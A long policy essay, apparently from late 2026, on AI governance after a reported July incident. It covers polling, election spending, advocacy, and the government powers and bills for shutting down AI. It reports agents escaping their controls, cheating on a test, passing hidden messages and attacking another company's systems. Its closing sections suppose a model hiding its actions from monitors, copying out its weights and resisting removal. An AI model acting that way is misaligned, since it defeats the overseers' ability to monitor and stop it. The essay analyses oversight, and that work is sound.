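Much of the argument since July has been about facts that somebody could have established. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log every case in which an agent clearly acts against its developer's intentions, and to let independent investigators look for the root cause of the worst cases. The investigators would need more freedom than METR had. They would need to be able to choose their own questions and dates, examine the safeguards as well as the agents, and publish without the company's permission. A law could require such investigations for incidents above a certain level of seriousness, as American law does for plane crashes.

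Investigators also need to be able to run the model again. They could then see whether the attacks stop when every task is solvable, when the model is explicitly ordered to stay inside the enclosure, or when it has an easy way to give up. OpenAI's experiment with the ChatGPT setup is a good start, but outsiders cannot check the result. Higgins's view would gain a lot of support if one clear instruction made the behaviour disappear. It would be very hard to keep blaming the enclosure if the agents still broke out with every normal safeguard switched on.

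Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that anyone can find the real cause of an AI's misbehaviour. The July investigations are a partial answer, since OpenAI traced the cheating and the secret messages to a particular training run, largely by reading the reasoning that the agents had written down. This method will work only as long as models keep writing down their reasoning honestly and in a form that people can follow.

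The most useful preparation may be to say beforehand what would count as a warning, as the forecasters did in 2023. The deaths and damage in July 2026 came nowhere near the imagined disasters that had moved the sceptics' estimate from 0.10% to 0.25%. The agents got past their controls, which is closer to the finding that would have moved the sceptics to 1%, but they were trying to pass a test, not to survive a shutdown. The sceptics therefore had little reason, by their own standards, to change their estimates much. Politicians, company heads and campaigners have mostly not set any such standard, so they can still decide after each incident that it proves what they already thought.

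## Whether public concern turns into votes and laws

Politicians can interpret an incident such as the one in July 2026 however they like, unless voters care enough to press them for an answer. Since 2023 most Americans have told pollsters that they want AI to develop more slowly, but far fewer have voted accordingly. Pollsters distinguish *support*, which is whether people say they favour a measure when asked, from *salience*, which is how much an issue affects their vote. Support for restricting AI has been high throughout, but salience was very low until at least the summer of 2026. The AI issue that voters took up that autumn was data centres.

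### What Americans say when pollsters ask

YouGov, Gallup and the research group Rethink Priorities have all polled Americans on slowing or regulating AI, as have the AI Policy Institute and the Future of Life Institute, which both campaign for regulation. Newer figures come from *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026), by the Democratic polling firm Blue Rose Research; *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), which reports a poll by the magazine The Argument; and *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026), which describes a Fox News poll.

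| Date | Pollster and sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | YouGov, 20,810 adults | Support for a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development | 69% in favour |
| April 2023 | Rethink Priorities, about 2,400 adults | Support for a pause on some AI research | 51% in favour, 25% against |
| July 2023 | AI Policy Institute, 1,001 voters | Slow AI down or speed it up | 72% slow down, 8% speed up |
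| 2025 | Gallup, about 3,100 adults | Keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly | 80% in favour |
| Autumn 2025 | Future of Life Institute, 2,000 adults | Whether anyone should develop superhuman AI | 64% said never, or not until it is proven safe |
| January 2026 | Blue Rose Research, 8,559 people | "the current pace at which artificial intelligence (AI) is advancing" | 57% too fast, 26% about right, 2% too slow |
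| May 2026 | Balara, registered voters | How urgent it is for the government to address AI regulation | 40% extremely, 37% very |
| May–June 2026 | The Argument, 3,008 registered voters | Whether AI is likely to cause human extinction | 27% likely |

Poll results depend heavily on the wording. YouGov and Rethink Priorities asked about a pause in the same month, and their results differ by 18 points. When Blue Rose asked about AI's "long-term impact" on society, 18% were optimistic and 39% pessimistic, but when it asked about AI's "future development", 44% were optimistic and 41% pessimistic. Still, in both of the polls that let people ask for faster progress, hardly anyone did. An Ipsos poll described in tokenfeed's *AI is eating jobs* found that more than 60% of both Republicans and Democrats wanted development to slow down.

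Most of these questions mention no downside. Gallup's comes closest, since its wording includes the possibility that the rules might slow AI down, but many people want that anyway. A poll that described a pause as giving up new medicines, or letting China catch up, would be a much harder test of support.

### Where AI ranks among other issues

Few people name AI when pollsters ask about the country's biggest problems. Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026) gave 1,012 likely voters a list and asked them to choose "the biggest issue facing the country today" and then the second biggest. AI was the first or second choice of 4%, compared with 46% for the cost of living. AI got 3% on the same question in Puck's *April 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026). Gallup lets people answer in their own words, and about 1% have named AI. Pew's February 2025 ranking of 24 national problems did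 not include AI, so it doesn't show how AI would have ranked.

Some campaigners think low salience is less of an obstacle than it was. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, writes in *Overton window shift amnesia* that "Americans rank AI danger as more important than abortion or guns." She cites no poll but probably had Blue Rose's in mind, because Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reported that AI had overtaken guns, climate change and abortion in that firm's ranking. Echelon's June figures also put AI ahead, at 4% compared with 2% each for abortion and gun rights, but that gap is smaller than the poll's margin of error.

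So the claim is roughly right about AI, but less impressive than it sounds. AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in Blue Rose's ranking, though it had risen more than any other in a year. Abortion has also become much easier to overtake. In AP-NORC's *2026* (2025), an open-ended survey about priorities for the coming year, 4% mentioned abortion or women's rights, down from 16% a year earlier. These polls also asked about AI rather than its dangers, so someone who fears losing a job to a chatbot would give the same answer as someone who fears extinction.

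In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but 25% thought so without listing AI among their top two issues. That leaves about 2% who both expected extinction and listed AI. Since 6% of voters listed AI, about two-thirds of them must have done so for other reasons.

All these rankings date from before the Hugging Face incident, so they can't show whether the attention AI got in September 2026 has lasted.

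An issue can rank low among voters' priorities and still influence politicians. Gun rights are near the bottom of the same lists, yet few American politicians ignore gun owners, because some gun owners will vote against a candidate on that issue alone and belong to organisations that tell them when to do so. People who fear extinction from AI might have similar influence with 2% of the vote, but only if they were willing to switch parties over it.

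### Why popular measures stall

*Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014), the best-known study of whether American policy follows public opinion, examined 1,779 policy questions from 1981 to 2002. It found that the preferences of average citizens had almost no effect on policy after accounting for those of the rich and of organised interests. Critics replied that the rich and the middle class agreed on about nine in ten of those questions, and that where they disagreed, the rich got their way only 53% of the time. The finding that organised interests influence policy has held up better, and the groups with a stake in AI policy are well funded and well organised.

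Leading the Future, the largest network of AI super PACs (groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections), wants light regulation. An OpenAI executive and OpenAI investors have provided much of the network's money. Its main opponent, Public First, received $20 million from Anthropic and supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an analysis by The Intercept, reports that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the 2026 primaries.

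They spent $21.3 million of that against Alex Bores, who had written an AI safety bill in the New York State Assembly and was running for Congress in Manhattan. He lost the Democratic primary in June. Bores thought the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", and one supporter has argued that he lost by far less than people had expected. Both may be true, but other legislators will also have noticed that someone who wrote a fairly modest bill faced this much spending and lost. Even if the industry wins few races, the prospect of a $20 million fight could discourage legislators from proposing laws.

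The networks became more cautious after the primaries. By 26 October, Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on the general election and still had $34 million. Its side was facing a backlash from both parties, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

Meanwhile, voters gave politicians little reason to resist the money. In an April poll of 1,001 registered voters (Fox News, 2026), 51% said the Democrats would handle AI better and 46% said the Republicans would, a difference within the margin of error. A party can win votes by raising an issue that voters trust it to handle better, but neither party had a clear lead on AI.

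Other AI problems also compete for the time legislators give to AI. Seven in ten Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and 79% told Blue Rose they were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers. Children's safety attracts even more attention. The G7 countries focused on it more than any other AI risk when they discussed AI in 2026, and their ministers' declaration left out loss of control.

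### What the November midterms showed

On 3 November 2026 Democrats won control of Congress, and data centres were on the ballot in some places. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) counted 47 local measures in ten states. The side that wanted to restrict data centres won 46 of them, with 73% of about 260,000 votes. In Wilmington, Ohio, about 80% voted to overturn four decisions to rezone land for a data centre, even though the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed months earlier.

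Candidates had noticed the public's concern. Democrats ended long periods of Republican control of the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, and PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that all three winners had taken a hard line on data centres. An exit poll for the campaign group Climate Power gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on the issue among voters in battleground races, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). Climate Power has an interest in that result, but the gap is much wider than in April, when the parties were nearly tied on AI.

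More than half of voters called AI data centres a major factor, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), and Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) treats this as evidence for the claim in its title. But voters could call any number of things a major factor, while Echelon's respondents had to choose two. CBS News also found that data centres were not the most important issue, and that most Republicans opposed having one nearby but still voted mainly for Republicans. CBS News' broader analysis (2026) attributes the Republican defeat to the economy. Lundry agrees, and calls it an affordability election in which data centres were the part that voters could see.

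The industry's election spending also had poor results. Crypto and AI super PACs together spent $250 million on the midterms. White (2026) calculated in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* that their side had lost nine of the twelve competitive races with a result by the next morning. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the AI groups' largest bet in the general election failed in that state and that most of the Republicans they had backed lost. Public First called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation.

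That is an exaggeration. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that about $170 million of the $250 million came from the crypto industry, so the combined figures mostly reflect crypto's failure. Republicans in close races were also likely to do badly whatever voters thought of AI. Still, the results show that the industry's money can't protect a candidate in a bad year, which may make legislators less afraid of it.

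### Does anger about data centres help?

Someone who wants to stop frontier AI might welcome the movement against data centres because it makes them harder to build. The movement has organised people in places where few had heard of AI safety, and it includes both Republicans and Democrats. Attitudes to AI and to data centres are connected. In Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* (2026), 67% of voters opposed data centres in their area, but 68% of those who considered AI innovative were in favour.

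Echelon's June poll suggests that AI itself explains only a small part of the opposition to data centres. When Echelon described a data centre that would "power artificial intelligence", 62% of respondents opposed having one in their community, compared with 53% when it described one for online searches and video streaming. Large majorities believed that data centres use too much water and strain the power grid.

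These complaints can be resolved without restricting frontier AI. A company that paid for its own power plant, recycled its water and built far from any town would satisfy many of the people who voted in November, and it could still train any model it wanted. A ban in one county may also just move the building to the next. The movement could still slow AI down as a side effect, by making computing power scarcer and more expensive.

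It is also unclear whether voters whose concern starts with data centres will go on to worry about extinction. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the reverse in experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made them more worried about catastrophe and no less worried about present harms, so advocates can raise extinction without damaging other causes. The experiments did not test whether talking about electricity bills makes people more or less interested in extinction.

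I think politicians learned from the midterms that they can oppose AI companies and win, but they have not learned that voters will reward them for limiting what those companies train.

### How a policymaker gets from awareness to action

The public is only one route to political will. The other is to persuade the people in charge, and Segerie (2026), in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, describes this as a funnel. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie runs CeSIA, a French think tank that briefs officials about AI risk. In his model a policymaker passes through four levels:

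- **Level 0:** knows that serious people think there is a big problem.
- **Level 1:** is convinced that AI poses an existential risk.
- **Level 2:** actively pushes for measures against it.
- **Level 3:** keeps pushing when this is costly or nobody else will.

Some people drop out at each level. Segerie uses "political will" to mean the result of this funnel across the 100 to 1,000 people who set, enforce and explain AI policy. He thinks most of them have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk, and estimates that at least a third of the policymakers he has met at international forums were not even at Level 0.

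The US Congress is further along. About 40 members, or 7%, had publicly discussed loss of control or human-level AI by mid-2026, and the number had been doubling roughly every five and a half months. At that rate a majority would have done so by the autumn of 2027, but growth will probably slow because the members who were easiest to interest came first. Talking about the subject is only Level 0 or 1, and Segerie counts about three members at Level 3.

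He blames a shortage of advocates. American AI governance has about 3.6 researchers for each advocate, and he would like at least as many advocates as researchers. Of the 97 meetings that senior European Commission officials held on AI in 2023, 84 were with industry and 12 with civil society. He also argues that one conversation rarely changes anyone's mind, citing a study by Broockman and Kalla in which ten-minute doorstep conversations, one of the most effective methods known, shifted attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations. Advocates therefore have to repeat their message, but funders dislike paying for the same message twice.

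Segerie admits that his own organisation does the work he wants funded. Some of his evidence also looks weaker on inspection. He reported that only one of 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI used the word "takeover". A reader used an AI model to search the submissions for the idea rather than the word, and found 108 that mentioned loss of control or something similar. Segerie accepted the correction, but replied that fewer than 1% discussed outright extinction or disempowerment.

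The model's levels also mix what people believe with what they do. Another reader proposed eight steps, with separate ones for policymakers who are worried in private and those who have said so in public. That gap matters because a policymaker can be convinced and still not act. Another briefing would not have helped the member of the European Parliament who told PauseAI that she agreed but could not act without public support. Segerie treats public pressure as a second funnel, mostly independent of the first, but the member's case suggests that policymakers get stuck in the first funnel without public pressure.

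People can also act to limit AI without believing anything about superintelligence. For example, a governor might restrict data centres to keep electricity bills down.

### Ask for what you want, or for what you can get?

In 2023 Connor Leahy, who then ran the AI company Conjecture, and his colleague Gabe called it lying when people privately wanted AI development to stop but publicly asked for something milder. They also think it fails as a strategy, because every expert who endorses a compromise makes those who want a halt look like extremists. In their view, a halt would stop seeming extreme if everyone who believed in one said so. Yudkowsky takes the same side in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*.

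One reader replied that somebody who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15. That seems right as long as they admit to wanting $20 when asked. Another reader doubted that most people at AI companies and the foundations that fund safety work wanted a halt, in which case their silence hid nothing. But Leahy and Gabe are more convincing about how silence affects everyone else. Segerie describes a joint statement by about ten organisations, most of which had signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. It referred to "unacceptable risks" without naming any, because the drafters feared that officials would stop reading. An official who read only that statement would not know which risks the drafters meant.

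Plain speaking has persuaded some legislators. ControlAI employee Samuel Buteau assembled a cross-party group of Canadian members of parliament who signed a statement about superintelligence, and parliamentary hearings followed. As in ControlAI's British campaign, those who signed may have been the members most open to persuasion.

Warning about extinction seems to work less well with the public. In a randomised trial published in March 2026, the Social Change Lab had 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI and measured how willing they were to act. Environmental harm scored highest on the lab's index at 100, job losses scored 58, and extinction scored lowest at 14. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action, and people find it hard to be angry about something that has not happened. The trial measured the effect of reading about a harm once, so it doesn't show what years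 of campaigning would do.

I think both sides are partly right, because they have different audiences in mind. A legislator who has to defend a law against lobbyists needs to know what it is for, but a voter who wants to protect children from chatbots can support an independent regulator without having a view on extinction. Such voters may be satisfied once the regulator has dealt with the chatbots, even if it hasn't addressed extinction risk.

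Even modest bills can meet wide opposition. Most of the industry fought SB 1047, though it would not have stopped anyone from training a model. California did pass the narrower transparency bill that came next, and New York passed Bores's bill, but neither would slow development much.

### Do radicals help moderates?

Demanding a worldwide halt might make smaller measures look reasonable, even if nobody adopts the halt. Sociologists call this a *radical flank effect* and have tested for it in other movements.

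*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and one about climate change. Participants judged a moderate group, and some also read about a more radical group in the same movement. When the radical group used extreme methods, such as destroying property, the moderate group gained support because it seemed less radical by comparison. Extreme aims alone did not have this effect.

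*Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) found something similar for real protests. The study surveyed 1,415 British people before and after Just Stop Oil blocked the M25 motorway around London in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. The rise was small, and because the study had no comparison group, something else that happened that month could explain it.

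In the six experiments in *The activist's dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff found that people supported a movement less when its protests were highly disruptive or harmful.

These results give little reason to expect the same effect from Yudkowsky and MIRI. Their aims are radical, but they pursue them through books, draft treaties and legal protests, and in the 2022 experiments radical aims alone did not produce the effect. The studies also measured sympathy for organisations, not votes in a legislature. If people who want a halt have made pacing look moderate, they have probably done so in some other way, such as by persuading company employees that the danger is real.

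### What result would settle it?

Better surveys could settle fairly cheaply whether voters care enough about AI for it to change their vote. Pollsters could ask several thousand voters to name the most important issue in their own words, and ask everyone who says AI what worries them about it. They could also ask people to choose between two invented candidates whose party, views on the economy and position on frontier AI vary at random. If a promise to pause frontier AI won over even 5% of the other party's voters, politicians in close races would have a strong reason to make it. The large majorities for slowing down would have little effect on elections if the promise won over almost nobody.

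The argument about messages needs a different test. ControlAI or CeSIA could randomly assign legislators to briefings on either extinction or familiar harms, then compare which bills each group sponsored over the next two years. I expect the extinction briefing would produce fewer supporters but more of them at Level 3.

One election result would not prove much, because candidates win and lose for many reasons, as Bores's race shows. A state ballot measure that limited the training of frontier models without restricting data centres would be more informative. California would be the obvious place for one, since most of the companies are there and would spend heavily to defeat it. If the measure won close to the 73% that voters gave to data centre restrictions in November, that would be strong evidence that the public cares about frontier AI. If it lost in towns that had just voted to keep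 data centres out, campaigners would know that those voters had been worried about their electricity bills rather than frontier AI.

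## Whether governments have the power to order a shutdown

Congress has never passed a law for stopping an AI training run. A president who wanted to stop one today would have to adapt a law meant for wars, sanctions or exports. Some governments now make companies report dangerous incidents, and in 2026 members of Congress proposed bills that would let the US government act on such reports. As of early December, none had become law.

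### What a president could try today

Congress wrote the Defense Production Act in 1950 to increase production during Korean War shortages, and it contains no clear power to forbid a company from making something. If national defence requires it, the president can make companies put government orders first and can decide who gets scarce materials, services and facilities. The act also lets officials demand information, and President Biden used that power in 2023 to require AI developers to share safety test results. To stop a training run, the government could order so much computing power from a data centre that the company had none left for its model. But officials would need some use for the chips, and a judge might see the order as a pretext.

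The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 is the basis for most American sanctions. It lets the president block transactions and freeze property after declaring an emergency, but the threat must come wholly or largely from abroad and the property must involve some foreign interest. A company's foreign shareholders might satisfy the property requirement. The foreign-threat requirement is harder to meet, because if a model escaped its developer's control in Texas, the threat would be mostly domestic. Congress also exempted "information or informational materials", and in 2020 a federal judge cited that exemption when he stopped President Trump from banning new downloads of TikTok. An AI company would probably argue that the exemption also covers a model's weights.

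Section 706 of the Communications Act comes closest to a power to order a shutdown. During a war or threat of war, the president can close "any facility or station for wire communication" or take it over, with compensation for the owner. In other emergencies, the power covers only radio stations and devices that emit radio waves. Congress added the wire provision in January 1942, weeks after Pearl Harbor, and no president has used it on the internet. The wire provision might let a president cut a data centre's connections, which would keep a model away from customers and other companies' computers, but a training run inside the building could continue.

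The US government has taken AI models offline using export controls. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted foreigners' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Commerce lifted the controls later that month. Under the same order, a company that could check nationality would have kept serving Americans, and its American staff could have kept training the next model.

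A president could also order a shutdown without clear legal authority and hope that the courts upheld it. In April 1952 Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. Eight weeks later the Supreme Court ruled that he could not do this without authority from Congress. An unlawful order might stop a training run for a while, but within hours the company's lawyers would be asking a judge to suspend the order.

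### Europe and Britain

The European Union has a clearer power, but it applies only to models on the European market. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can tell a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine companies that refuse. The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can evaluate a model itself and may hold talks with the company before acting. EU courts can review its decisions. But the act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so if a laboratory in California lost control of a model it had never released, the Commission could do little except keep that model off the European market.

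The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets British ministers make temporary emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to people's welfare. These can prohibit activities or take over property. They lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would let ministers give orders to data centres and other essential services when a cyber threat endangered national security, which is closer to a last-resort power over AI. Ministers could perhaps use either power to close a British data centre, but companies train most frontier models elsewhere.

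### How evidence reaches officials

Officials have to know about an incident before they can order a shutdown over it. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require developers to report serious incidents, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares those laws.

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's law takes effect the same day, and from 2028 it will require large developers to have an independent audit every year.

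SB 53 has a large gap because it counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if somebody dies or gets hurt. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, so that part of the law would not have required a report. Another part covers models that deceive their developers to get around monitoring, but whether it applied is arguable. The July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would close the gap by counting any loss of control.

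Under these state laws, a governor would learn of a danger, but no official could stop the model, so only the company could end the danger.

### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is Trump's preferred name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of control that companies should set up:

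1. The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and ensures that they do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls again.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the problems get fixed.

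The accord creates no legal duties. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding" and Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". The four layers could catch warnings like the one that OpenAI's staff dismissed in June. But an auditor who found a loss of control would report it to the company's own board, which would decide whether to stop.

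In practice the administration has gone further than the accord. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the administration has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. They also write that a proposed law requiring official approval for each new model would, in effect, formalise the administration's current approach. Informal approval lets officials delay a release quickly, but a company has little chance of appealing when no law sets out how officials should decide.

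### What Congress has proposed

Two days after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems. The secretary of homeland security could order them to do so after consulting the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence, according to Lieu's office, in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026).

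The bill covers incidents including unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does $100 million of damage. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* reports that it also covers a model hiding an ability from its monitors or sabotaging a shutdown instruction. Officials could therefore act on a warning sign before anyone was hurt. The bill also covers a "loss-of-control scenario", which *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) describes as a risky action that the developer did not intend. That description would cover the July attack and perhaps many smaller mistakes.

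The bill has two weaknesses. First, it may not cover unreleased models, one of which was responsible for most of the July attack. The bill applies to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a model that cost more than $100 million to train, so an unreleased model would be exempt if the revenue has to come from the dangerous model itself. Second, the fine for ignoring a shutdown order is small enough that a company that thought it was weeks away from superintelligence might decide to pay it. The fine is at most $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion over a year, while OpenAI was reportedly seeking money in September at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

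The bill that Senator Sanders and Representative Casar unveiled on 23 September goes much further. It would permanently ban any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment, and punish some violations with up to 20 years in prison, according to the Associated Press' *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). It would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists some of these, including the ability to deceive humans. Today's models can do that, so the bill, read strictly, might outlaw products now on sale.

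The same bill would pause advanced development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, which could take years. The department would have to hire most of its experts before it could write the rules, and its opponents would probably challenge those rules in court. The Department of Homeland Security opened about three months after Congress created it in 2002, but it was mostly a merger of existing agencies.

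The other proposals rely on testing. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the first FRONTIER Act on 23 July, seven weeks after the discussion draft it came from. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. It required developers to reduce this risk until the model's expected benefits outweighed it. If the benefits were as large as Amodei hopes, that test might permit a considerable chance of disaster.

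Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte's formal support. The new version would let the government block dangerous models but would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get official approval before releasing an advanced model. Both bills would leave the testing to independent organisations.

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. Its sponsors, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, released a discussion draft on 2 December. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test each model before the company released it or used it internally. The commerce secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, could limit how fast a company's models improved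 and require people to oversee its research. CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research, which Amodei's November proposals would only slow.

Anthropic had been circulating its own draft bill, which Politico published in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to block a dangerous model than it is now. The draft's threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, which headline writers also criticised, can't make it weaker than the July FRONTIER Act, because that act used almost the same figures.

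The courts offer another route. On 12 November Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They asked a judge to block further development of the most advanced models, Claims Journal reported that month. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote the companies' own leaders on the danger to humanity. The plaintiffs don't need Congress or the president to agree with them, but they have to show that they lost money or property because of the practices. In 2023 California's highest court held that an organisation can meet this test if it spent staff time countering the practice. Persuading a judge to halt an entire industry's research on this basis would be much harder than meeting the test.

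| Measure | Who could stop what | On what evidence | How soon | Review or other check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | European Commission: a model's availability in the EU | A breach of the rules or a serious risk | Often after talks with the company | EU courts |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Each company: its own models | Its own monitoring and audits | When it chooses | Its own board |
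| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security: a dangerous system | Loss of control, concealment, sabotage or serious harm | When the secretary finds an emergency | Consultation with two other officials; milder steps first |
| Sanders–Casar bill | New AI department: advanced development, then individual releases | None for the pause; company plans afterwards | Pause first, rules later | Advice from a scientific board |
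| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Commerce: dangerous models | Assessments by independent organisations | July version allowed 180 days to write the main rules | Independent assessors |
| MONITOR Act | Commerce: release of an advanced model | Tests by independent organisations | Before release | Independent assessors |
| SAFE AI draft | Commerce: a dangerous model | Government tests, or a serious and immediate danger | Emergency orders almost at once; most other powers after 18 months | Sponsors promise due process |
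| Public Citizen suit | A judge: further frontier development | Proof of unfair business practices | Probably months or years | Higher courts |

A company could usually challenge a federal agency's order in court as well, under the Administrative Procedure Act.

The proposals have become tougher since the summer. In September, a Senate draft would have let the government block unsafe models but would also have overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By December, none of the three bills based on testing would override stronger state laws. But passing one will be hard. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee by 17 September, and none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed will lapse. Democrats will control the next Congress,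 but Trump can veto what it passes, and overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both chambers.

### What a shutdown would involve

A model that runs in one place is fairly easy to switch off if its developer cooperates. The developer stops accepting requests, ends the running jobs and locks the accounts that could restart them. Training runs save their progress regularly, so stopping one usually wastes little work, and the developer can resume it if the alarm proves false.

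If the developer doesn't know what its system is doing, someone has to find the hardware it is running on. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, suggest tracing the system's internet address, as investigators do with hackers. They judged that governments could already track chip shipments and inspect data centres, but that there were still no working prototypes of chips that report their own location. A developer's own records are the quickest way to trace a system, but OpenAI still took about a week to connect the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents.

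Next, someone has to cut the system off. Closing user accounts stops customers from using it, and disconnecting the network stops it from reaching other computers, but only stopping the chips ends the computation. Large data centres have batteries and generators for power cuts, so turning off the grid supply would not be enough unless staff also switched off the backup power.

Officials would also have to avoid switching off services unrelated to AI. AI companies rent much of their computing power from cloud providers, whose data centers may also store hospital records or run a bank's website. An order should therefore name machines and accounts, not just an address. A mistake could do great harm. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Hospitals postponed operations and airlines cancelled thousands of flights.

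American hospitals already have to plan for losing their electronic records, and they could make similar plans for losing an AI model. Developers could keep an older model ready to take over, though it might share the newer one's fault. To test these plans, officials could order a company without warning to stop one cluster, then time the shutdown and count the outside services that failed. American nuclear plants have to hold a full emergency exercise every two years, but no AI company has a similar duty.

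All of this assumes the system is still in data centres. During the July attack, the models directing OpenAI's agents stayed on OpenAI's hardware, where the company could stop them. If a model copied its weights elsewhere, officials would have to find every copy. The size of frontier models gives some protection for now, because a copy would have to rent or hijack a lot of expensive hardware to run. Barnett and colleagues suggest that cloud providers, financial services and online job platforms should check their customers' identities to make this harder.

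A smaller model, or one spread across thousands of home computers, could be almost anywhere, and Barnett and colleagues warn that finding it might be "effectively impossible". Police have removed malicious software from ordinary computers before. In 2023 the FBI and its partners took over the network behind Qakbot, a malicious program on more than 700,000 computers, and sent the infected machines a command to uninstall it. This worked because Qakbot accepted commands from whoever controlled its servers. An AI system that had escaped human control might not accept commands from anyone, and could change its methods when its copies began to disappear.

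The remaining options are last resorts. Barnett and colleagues mention shutting down parts of the electricity grid as a subject for research, and are unsure whether anyone could stop such a system. RAND, an American research institute, examined extreme measures against a rogue AI in 2025 and found that they could do enormous damage and still fail. A blackout would stop hospitals and water pumps within days, but a copy of the AI with its own generator would keep running. A legal power to stop AI is therefore far more useful before a system spreads than afterwards.

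### The first 72 hours

Suppose at nine on a Monday morning in December 2026, an outside evaluator working at an AI company in San Francisco reports a serious loss of control. Copies of an unreleased model have hidden some of their actions from the company's monitors and sent large files, which may include the model's weights, to rented servers. The managers think the evaluator has misread the logs. The table shows what might happen next under present law and under the SAFE AI draft once fully in force.

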